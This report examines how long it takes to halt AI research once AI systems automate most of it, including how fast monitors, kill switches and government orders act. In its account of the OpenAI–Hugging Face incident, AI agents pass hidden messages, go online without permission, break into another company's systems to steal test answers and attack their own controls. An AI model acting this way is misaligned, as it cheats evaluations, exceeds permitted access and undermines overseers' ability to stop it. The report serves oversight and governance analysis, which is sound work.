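# The cost of shutdown delay when AI systems perform most AI research

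## What a halt would have to stop, and the argument about delay

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they increasingly use those systems in the research that leads to the next ones. If a company's leaders or a government decided that this research had become too dangerous to continue, it would go on until someone had passed on the order, found the running jobs and shut them down. While human researchers do the work, a delay of a few days allows a few days of ordinary progress. If AI systems did most of it, in many copies and at many times human speed, the same delay might allow progress that would take a human staff months. It is an open question whether AI research would move that fast, and whether this is a reason to authorise halt orders in advance.

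### The parts of AI research

AI research mixes science and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by the two main job titles at the leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. The largest computing jobs are training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers, often for weeks. Most experiments are far smaller, with a team changing one part of the training setup, training a small model and checking whether its score went up.

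*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, breaks the work down in more detail. Its title refers to the US government's database of tasks in about 1,000 occupations. It sorts AI R&D into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. It divides these phases into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, people have little or no part in the task.

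AI can be said to do "most of the research" once the tasks that take up most of the effort have reached 4 or 5 on that scale. Epoch AI does not set this threshold itself and calls its ratings subjective. Automated AI research in this sense means that AI systems choose, code, run and analyse experiments with little human work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small example from April 2026. The company gave a group of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own, running code and using tools) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel, and tried again. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the example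 is much stronger evidence that agents can do this kind of research than that they do it well.

No company has yet handed over a whole laboratory in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it expected to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The later system would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November the company still described humans as central to AI development. Elsewhere OpenAI has stated the 2028 expectation more modestly, saying that AI systems would do "a significant fraction" of its research alongside its own staff. That could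 be much less than most of the research, so OpenAI might meet its target before the argument about delay applies in full.

### What has to stop

From here on, "halt" means a stop to a developer's AI research, including its internal use of models it has already trained. A government can make a company withdraw a model from the public, or it can forbid new training runs. These narrower measures are easy to confuse with a halt, but neither stops the research.

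Withdrawing a product is not enough for a halt, because developers use their models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin using a new model before its release, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first run inside the companies that build them. Much regulation overlooks this internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the gap to habits from product law, under which a company's duties begin when it brings something to market. Internal use also gives outsiders nothing to observe, unlike a public release.

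A ban on new training runs affects more of the company's work, but it still allows existing models to write code, run small experiments and prepare data for the first run after the ban. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, whether or not the public can also use it. Privileged work is work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure: AI research itself, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the core systems. This is the useful boundary for a halt, and under it a developer could in principle go on serving customers. It is awkward to enforce, however, because the same model may be answering a customer's question on one machine and debugging its successor on another.

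OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how research can continue through a partial stop. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. "This did not halt all research," OpenAI wrote. On August 7 it confined its new model Astra to more secure research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss, as researchers found other uses for the chips. The episode does not test whether a full halt would work,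 because OpenAI did not attempt one, but it does show that work shifts to other models when a restriction covers only one.

Some writers want a much wider stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, and "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make such a moratorium possible on demand. They want that machinery in place beforehand. Stopping a single developer is a simpler problem, and any worldwide halt would require solving it many times.

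### Calls for the option to stop

In 2026 AI companies took up the idea of building the means to stop before anyone needs them. In an essay published on June 4, Anthropic argued that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. It expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less. Not everyone accepted the warning behind the proposal, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

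On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI will start to improve faster than people can understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. It had more than 1,300 signatories by August 4, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). By one early count, about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, with Anthropic's employees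 heavily over-represented.

The signatories were not asking for an immediate slowdown. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them "don't want a pause". Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, envisioned a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording understated the danger. Pachocki went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

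Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but does not include how long stopping may take among these requirements.

### Measuring delay and progress

Detection delay is the time from the start of a dangerous development until someone able to act learns of it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion on its own. Nolan reports that days passed before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. Until then, the people who could have stopped the models did not know they needed to.

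Shutdown delay is the time from the decision to halt until the research actually stops. If a chief executive orders a halt at noon on Monday and the last research agent stops at noon on Thursday, the shutdown delay is three days. The hours or weeks that people spend deciding, after they know, are not part of either delay.

Progress during those days can be measured against a reference pace, which is the rate of AI progress the same organisation would make with human researchers and no AI help. If a laboratory's staff would need a year to make a certain set of improvements unaided, that set is one year of progress at the reference pace. The progress multiplier is how many times faster than the reference pace the laboratory is actually progressing, so if it makes the same improvements in 36.5 days, the multiplier is 10. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of very rapid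 AI development, uses a similar term, but only for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods as opposed to more chips.

With a steady multiplier the arithmetic is short:

progress during the delay = progress multiplier × length of the delay

If AI makes research progress 10 times faster, a three-day shutdown delay allows thirty days of progress at the pace without AI. This multiplier is hard to measure because nobody can observe that pace once a whole laboratory works with AI. The multiplier also differs from the speed of the agents. A system that writes code a hundred times faster than a person will speed up progress by much less than a hundred times if its experiments have to wait for chips or its code has to wait for a human reviewer.

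### The argument, step by step

The case for preparing a halt in advance has three premises and two conclusions.

1. Automated AI research makes AI progress faster per calendar day.
2. Shutdown delay does not shrink in step.
3. Progress made during the delay is harmful or hard to undo.
4. So the cost of a given delay grows as research speeds up.
5. So people should make part of the decision to halt beforehand, and the order should take effect at once.

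Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and experts disagree about how large the effect is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock, as long as there is computing power to run them, and that their improvements could produce even better researchers. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep accelerating progress by improving AI software, without any more hardware. But the participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop also described futures in which the gains fizzle out or the tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else. They doubted that evidence gathered along the way would settle in advance which future to expect, because each camp can explain away the other's findings.

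Premise 2 is about institutions. Chan and colleagues argue that human and institutional responses may not speed up alongside AI. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond raised the same worry in a post that thezvi reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Hammond wrote that human friction used to create automatic buffers between one model and the next, and that once AI research is fully automated, a jump in ability that now takes three to six months could come at least every 24 hours. This is an aggressive forecast, and Hammond supports it partly by extending the trend in how often companies release models, which is a poor measure of how much better the models get.

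The premise allows delays to shrink somewhat. If the multiplier rises tenfold while better tools cut the shutdown delay in half, five times as much progress still happens during the delay. The premise fails only if stopping speeds up by the same factor as research. That is conceivable, since developers can monitor software agents continuously, which they could never do with human staff.

Premise 3 mixes fact and value. It is a factual question whether a few extra months' worth of progress would have an irreversible result, such as a stolen model or a method that everyone now knows, but whether that counts as harm on balance depends partly on what one hopes to gain from the same progress. OpenAI would reply that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, so some of the progress made during a delay in shutting down might help protect against harm.

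Step 4 depends only on premises 1 and 3, because it concerns a delay of fixed length. Applying it to real life also requires premise 2, because real delays might have shortened in the meantime.

Step 5 is a recommendation, so measurement alone could not establish it. It involves two separate legal devices. With a pre-authorised order, officials settle the legal basis, the conditions and who may issue it before any emergency. An immediately effective order binds the developer at once, and any hearing or appeal comes afterwards. Neither shortens detection delay. Someone could accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject both devices, on the ground that a mistaken halt would take effect as quickly as a justified one, or that nobody should hold such a power. A cap on the speed of research, if it worked, would lower the cost of delay without any standing order to halt.

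## Where the time goes between a warning and a completed stop

According to premise 2, shutdown delay does not shrink in proportion as research gets faster. This is hard to judge for the delay as a whole because stopping research involves very different kinds of work. Software can cut off a computing job in seconds, while a government department may need an afternoon to produce a letter, so the premise could be false for the cutoff but true for the letter.

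### Six stages

The first stage is noticing, when a monitoring program raises an alert, an employee sees something odd, or an outsider calls. The second is verification, when someone finds out whether the signal is real and what it means. Both stages count as detection delay, because a person with an unexplained alert does not yet know of the danger.

The time spent deciding starts when someone with the power to stop the work learns of the warning. This time is not part of either delay, but the research continues during it, so a slow decision matters as much as a slow shutdown.

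Shutdown delay covers the remaining steps, which are issuing the order, carrying it out and confirming that it worked. Issuing the order puts the decision into a form that people or machines must obey. Carrying it out means stopping the jobs, and confirming means checking that nothing is still running. The check adds nothing to the delay if everything stopped at the first attempt, but if something was missed, the delay lasts until somebody finds it.

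| Stage | Part of which delay | Who controls it | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Detection delay | The developer, sometimes an outsider | Most of it, wherever monitors are running |
| Verifying | Detection delay | The developer's security and research staff | Collecting and sorting the evidence |
| Deciding | Neither | Company leaders, staff on call, or officials | Little, unless people have agreed a rule beforehand |
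| Issuing the order | Shutdown delay | Whoever decided | Nearly all of it inside a company, much less for a legal order |
| Carrying it out | Shutdown delay | The developer | Nearly all of it |
| Confirming | Shutdown delay | The developer | The search for leftover jobs |

A government that wants a halt controls only two of these stages, deciding and issuing the order. For the others, it depends on the developer or on third parties who happen to have seen something. A company can also change the sequence by pausing a job before investigating, so that the job isn't running during verification.

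### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use, with added safeguards against helping hackers. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, meaning a way around those safeguards. Three days after the release the US government forced both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give most of the times, all of them Eastern:

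- June 11, evening: Amazon warns senior officials about the jailbreak. At least five other companies call officials that evening or the next morning.
- June 12, early: officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, by one official's account.
- June 12, 1 p.m.: the government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down.
- June 12, about 5:30 p.m.: a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick places the models under export controls. Anthropic put its arrival at 5:21.
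- June 12, about 10 p.m.: users have lost access.

The two sides disagree about what happened that morning. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before its warning that it considered Fable a national security threat. That would mean the officials were still deciding among themselves, whereas on the official's account they had already decided what they wanted and were trying to get it by persuasion.

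Of the stages that followed the warning to officials, verifying and deciding took the longest, about 15 to 20 hours from the calls on Thursday evening to the demand at 1 p.m. on Friday. The binding letter came four hours and twenty minutes after the demand, and the cut-off followed at most about four hours and forty minutes later. Noticing the problem may have taken longer than any of these stages, but no more than about two days, because Fable had been public only since June 9.

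Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government. Strictly speaking, detection delay ended with that first message, since Anthropic could have withdrawn the model itself. Anthropic did not think the flaw justified that. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Part of the delay was therefore a dispute about what the evidence meant, and better monitoring would not have settled it because both sides had already seen the jailbreak.

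The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still online. They were cut off nine hours after the call, and the government took about half of that time to send anything in writing. Anthropic had not complied with the telephone demand, but it complied with the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, while objecting to the legal process behind it.

It is less clear what filled the last four hours and forty minutes. Axios reported that Anthropic's executives kept arguing with officials after learning of the export rules, so the technical work may have taken only a fraction of that time. The order was also hard to obey as written, because it barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It therefore removed the models for everyone. An order simply to switch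 the models off would have left Anthropic with less to work out.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic also stopped using the models internally. The order applied to its foreign employees, and Axios reported that it immediately affected the company, where many foreign-born workers need the models. Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users", but it did not mention American employees or automated internal jobs, and the order did not require it to cut off either one. Its other models stayed available throughout.

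The episode therefore shows how long it took to withdraw a product, not how long a halt would take. The withdrawal was also unusually easy to confirm, because Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people and any of them could see that it was gone. Nobody outside the company could have seen whether an internal research agent had stopped.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the second case, which took place mostly inside an AI developer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report allow a much more detailed timeline than was possible for the Fable case. Times are in UTC.

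- May 12: an agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
- May 26: agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team observes some of the activity.
- June 27: a security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advise that the evaluation need not stop.
- July 5: after an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected service offline.
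- July 7: the hacking evaluations resume.
- July 8: agents regain access to the internet.
- July 11 to 13: agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were behind it.
- July 19, 12:03: a new alert reaches OpenAI. At 17:37 responders begin stopping the evaluation runs.
- July 20: OpenAI connects its models with the intrusion, blocks the evaluation and, as a first measure, denies all outbound network access to the isolated environments that agents work in.
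- July 23: staff report that all work involving the responsible family of models has been shut down.
- July 25: OpenAI stops all training and use of the model chiefly responsible, and of models derived from it.
- July 29: OpenAI shuts down one more saved copy from the same family, which it had missed.

Detection took by far the longest. Sixty-eight days passed between the first message in May and the alert on July 19. Even counting only from July 8, when the agents got back online, detection took eleven and a half days. Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert.

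Most of those weeks passed after people at OpenAI first noticed something in late May. They noticed something again on June 27 and July 5, but they lacked a shared understanding of what they had seen. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, although another team had seen some of this communication more than a month before. The leaders treated the incident as a compromised service, repaired the service and restarted the evaluations.

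The failure on June 27 was different. The responders that day had linked the activity to the right evaluation and had seen that agents were using it to communicate and move through the network. They could have recommended a stop but advised against one. On a strict reading, detection delay ended that day, and a mistaken decision caused the following 22 days of delay. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. The staff on call were looking at behaviour that OpenAI later described as the first known case of its kind, and a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce some alarming activity.

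OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have changed the outcome. It already had AI systems that read other models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI wrote that the version in use by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been July 10 at the latest, nine days before the alert that led to the stop. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what happened in the incident. An earlier page also might not have led to a stop, since the right people received the June 27 alert and were not persuaded by it.

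The shutdown took several days, and the exact number depends on what counts as its end. The evaluation was blocked within a day. About four days passed before staff reported that the whole model family was shut down, and the July 25 stop suggests that some work on the main model had continued even then. The leftover copy was found ten days after the first runs stopped. OpenAI has not said when it decided to withdraw the entire family, so it may have spent some of those ten days deciding. Still, the last copy was running six days after staff reported a complete stop. It was getting little traffic, and perhaps nothing came of it, but a complete halt requires finding such copies.

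### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI changed its procedure within weeks and described the new one in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

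The second half-hour changes what happens when people are unsure. On June 27 the evaluation continued because people were unsure. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had reached the highest severity level. On July 19 the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 if responders had been paged at 12:03. They began stopping runs five hours after 12:33, and in the meantime the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems.

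In effect, OpenAI has made part of the decision in advance. Responders now judge only whether the alarm is false, instead of weighing an experiment's value against a vague danger, and the rule determines what happens next. OpenAI is also drafting escalation triggers based on severity and deciding who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

The two half-hours add up to at most an hour, starting when the monitors detect something. There is no limit on how long a danger may exist before that. The rule also doesn't cover everything a developer does. In August it covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. For Astra it covered any use with tools. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives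 a company some reason to keep the coverage narrow.

Most of the checking before a person gets involved is now automatic, with AI detecting possible problems and doing a growing share of the verification. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which detectors first inspect a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow, and human responders come last.

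OpenAI wants to go further and have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would use an automatic trigger, a rule that starts a stop when a set condition is met, with no human decision at that moment. Part of the system this requires already exists. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks jobs using models across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job. When that job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The 35-second delay occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire, and OpenAI is trying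 to eliminate it.

By the same account, monitors can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, so in some cases the pause doesn't have to wait half an hour for a human. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. This default matters because the agents in July attacked the infrastructure around them, and OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls themselves.

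A research agent that cannot get model output cannot write its next line of code, so this system is close to the kind of switch a halt would need. But blocking model output might not stop an ordinary training job that an agent has already started, since such a job can run for days without using a finished model. In November the system covered all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models and was still being extended to other research. The leftover copy of July 29 showed that a stop can miss anything that is not on the list of what is running.

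### What remains at human speed

Premise 2 now looks wrong about carrying out a stop, at least at a developer with central control of its jobs. In July, OpenAI needed about four days to get from the first stopped runs to a report that a family of models was down. In November, it could cut off a tracked job in 35 seconds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because stopping one job is much easier than stopping a family of models, but research would still have to speed up enormously to cancel out the improvement. OpenAI expects the improvement to continue. It wrote in August that models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models, and that its safeguards would therefore scale with what the models can do.

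Faster execution shortens only the last part of the interval between a warning and a completed stop. If Amazon's warning reached officials at 8 p.m. on June 11, the models went offline about 26 hours later. Had Anthropic removed them the instant the letter arrived, it would still have taken more than 21 hours. At OpenAI, an instant stop on July 19 would have come after the agents had spent eleven and a half days back on the internet. How much research fits into such intervals depends on the progress multiplier.

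Deciding is the stage most likely to stay slow. OpenAI monitors for fairly definite events, such as an agent crossing a security boundary, and people can agree beforehand that such an event should stop a job. But judging whether a laboratory's research as a whole has become too dangerous to continue requires forecasts and a view of what the research is worth. No detector makes that judgement, and the people who would have to make it may disagree as sharply as Anthropic and the White House did over one jailbreak. Even if AI systems collected the evidence within minutes, those people could still argue for a week.

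Issuing a legal order also stays at human speed as long as officials have to find a legal basis and write the order during the emergency. To confirm a stop, a developer can search its own machines automatically, but a government then has to believe the result or send someone to check, and neither case shows how long that would take.

Two cases cannot establish how long stops take in general. Neither was a halt, and neither developer had handed most of its research to AI. Both cases are also known in detail because they became public crises. A company that notices and stops a misbehaving agent within minutes has no incident to report, so the public record probably makes detection look slower than it usually is. Both cases were also the first of their kind. People handle a second emergency faster than the first, and OpenAI's new rule suggests that it intends to respond faster next time.

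A real halt may well take longer. Stopping all research could put a company behind its rivals, whereas pausing an evaluation only deprives it of some test results, so its leaders would want more evidence before they agreed to a halt. Anthropic complied on the evening it received its order, and OpenAI was trying to stop its own agents, but a developer that wanted to keep going could dispute the facts, read the order narrowly, or be slow to look for what was still running.

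Premise 2 is about change over time, and the nearest thing to a test of it is a comparison of OpenAI before and after July 2026. The delays that engineers control fell very fast there once an accident made them a priority. There is no such comparison for the delays that officials control, because the government had never limited the release of a frontier model before the Fable order.

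## How much faster automated research makes AI progress

By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, as premise 1 requires. How large the effect would become once AI systems did most of the work is much less certain. Serious estimates run from about twofold to thirtyfold or more, partly because people disagree about computing power and partly because they quote numbers that measure different things.

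### Speed, copies, labour and progress

Someone who calls automated researchers "50 times faster" could mean any of four things. Thinking speed is how quickly one copy of a model works compared with a person. The number of copies is how many run at once. Total research labour multiplies the two, so ten copies working at five times human speed supply the labour of 50 people of equal skill. AI progress is how fast the models themselves improve, which the progress multiplier measures.

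If AI agents speed up only some research tasks, overall progress speeds up by less. Suppose a team needs 100 days to find and test an improvement: 60 days for writing code and analysing results, 25 for waiting for experiments to finish on the chips it has, and 15 for reviews and decisions that people keep for themselves. If agents make the coding and analysis 50 times faster, those 60 days shrink to 1.2. The other 40 days don't change, so the project takes 41.2 days, which is only about 2.4 times as fast as before.

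Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster (0.6 in the example), and s is how many times faster that work gets (50). Even infinitely fast agents would make the project only 2.5 times as fast, because 40 of the 100 days would stay the same. If the agents could take over work that fills 95 percent of the original time, the same fiftyfold gain would make the project 14.5 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, they would have to take over about 92 percent.

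The law treats the work as fixed, but agents can change what work is needed. They might catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing, or learn from a small experiment what used to take a large one, which would also shorten the 25 days of waiting. They can also create new queues. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its agents produced more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

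The effect also depends on whether the extra labour comes from speed or from copies. Fifty copies can test fifty ideas side by side, but none can build on a result that nobody has obtained yet, and some will duplicate each other's work. A single researcher who thinks 50 times faster has neither problem. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate the difference in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). On their median assumptions, AI software would improve 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 5.5 times as fast with researchers who think 30 times faster. For a factor of 50, the same formula gives 3.2 and 7.1 times as fast.

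### What the companies have measured

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. A workday here is eight hours, so the ratio is roughly equivalent to one agent per researcher running around the clock. Running time does not measure how much useful work the agents did. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their output, and in the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

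The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises new figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents' running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Between March and October, their success rate without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent on delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

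The agents' record was also uneven. According to Udinmwen, they did well at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). By Amdahl's law, tasks like these take up a growing share of the time as other work speeds up, and OpenAI expects this too. Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued the usage at list prices and found that it doubled about once a month, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double.

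Anthropic's figures are higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. In March, the company polled 130 research employees, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers have overestimated such gains before.

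A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they would be indifferent at 40 percent, and the alternative was having no agents, then 60 people with agents produced about as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. Respondents may not have thought the question through that far, but the gap between 1.7 and 4 shows that self-reports are weak evidence.

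Another problem with code is that much of it never becomes a finished product. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an economics blog post, discusses work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on how AI affects each stage of software production. AI use increased the number of lines written more than tenfold, but the number of software releases rose far less.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a more direct measure of automation, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would need to do them and is based partly on ratings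 by Anthropic's own model. Even if the AI-led 26 percent had taken no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still led.

### The closest thing to a measured multiplier

These figures all describe research effort or activity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the progress multiplier because it estimates how fast the models improved. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems. The equivalent of two and a half of its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

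The staff used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

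The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, replots METR's graph and shows that a one-time jump also fits the data well. On this account, Anthropic's scores jumped when the Mythos models arrived, then climbed 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues that a jump without later acceleration does not explain the data, but if a jump explains even part of the rise, a single slope overstates the continuing pace.

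METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) was not the explanation. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

That guess allows a rough conversion to the progress multiplier. At 1.9 times the historical rate, the gain is 0.9, of which AI would account for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times its historical rate. Relative to that pace, the multiplier is about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest forecast from the group behind AI 2027, instead compares the AI-driven pace with the historical rate and gets 1.7. The gap between 1.6 and 1.7 is much smaller than METR's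 uncertainty.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, though the two are hardly independent. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

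The multiplier of 1.6 is about what one would expect from the 100-day example for a company whose staff merge eight times as much code and believe they produce four times as much. This supports premise 1 for the partial automation of 2026, but it doesn't establish what happens at full automation, because AI still led only about a quarter of the work.

### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

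Davidson and Houlden model a case beyond that evidence, in which a developer replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This gives the developer 900 times the research labour. Its stock of chips stays the same, so all further progress has to come from software, by which they mean everything other than more computing power, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around an AI model.

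The model then runs a feedback loop. Better software makes the AI systems more capable and cheaper to run, which adds research labour, and that labour further improves the software. Whether the loop accelerates depends mainly on three parameters.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves when the AI researchers first start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Their formula gives 15, the product of the 2.8 and 5.5 above. They also drew on *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, for which interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine the same 30 fast copies of each employee. Five researchers estimated the speed-up in overall progress, with answers from 2 to 20 and a geometric mean of 5. That implies about 10 for software alone, since software has accounted for roughly half of recent progress. When the researchers estimated each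 source of speed-up separately, the total came to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

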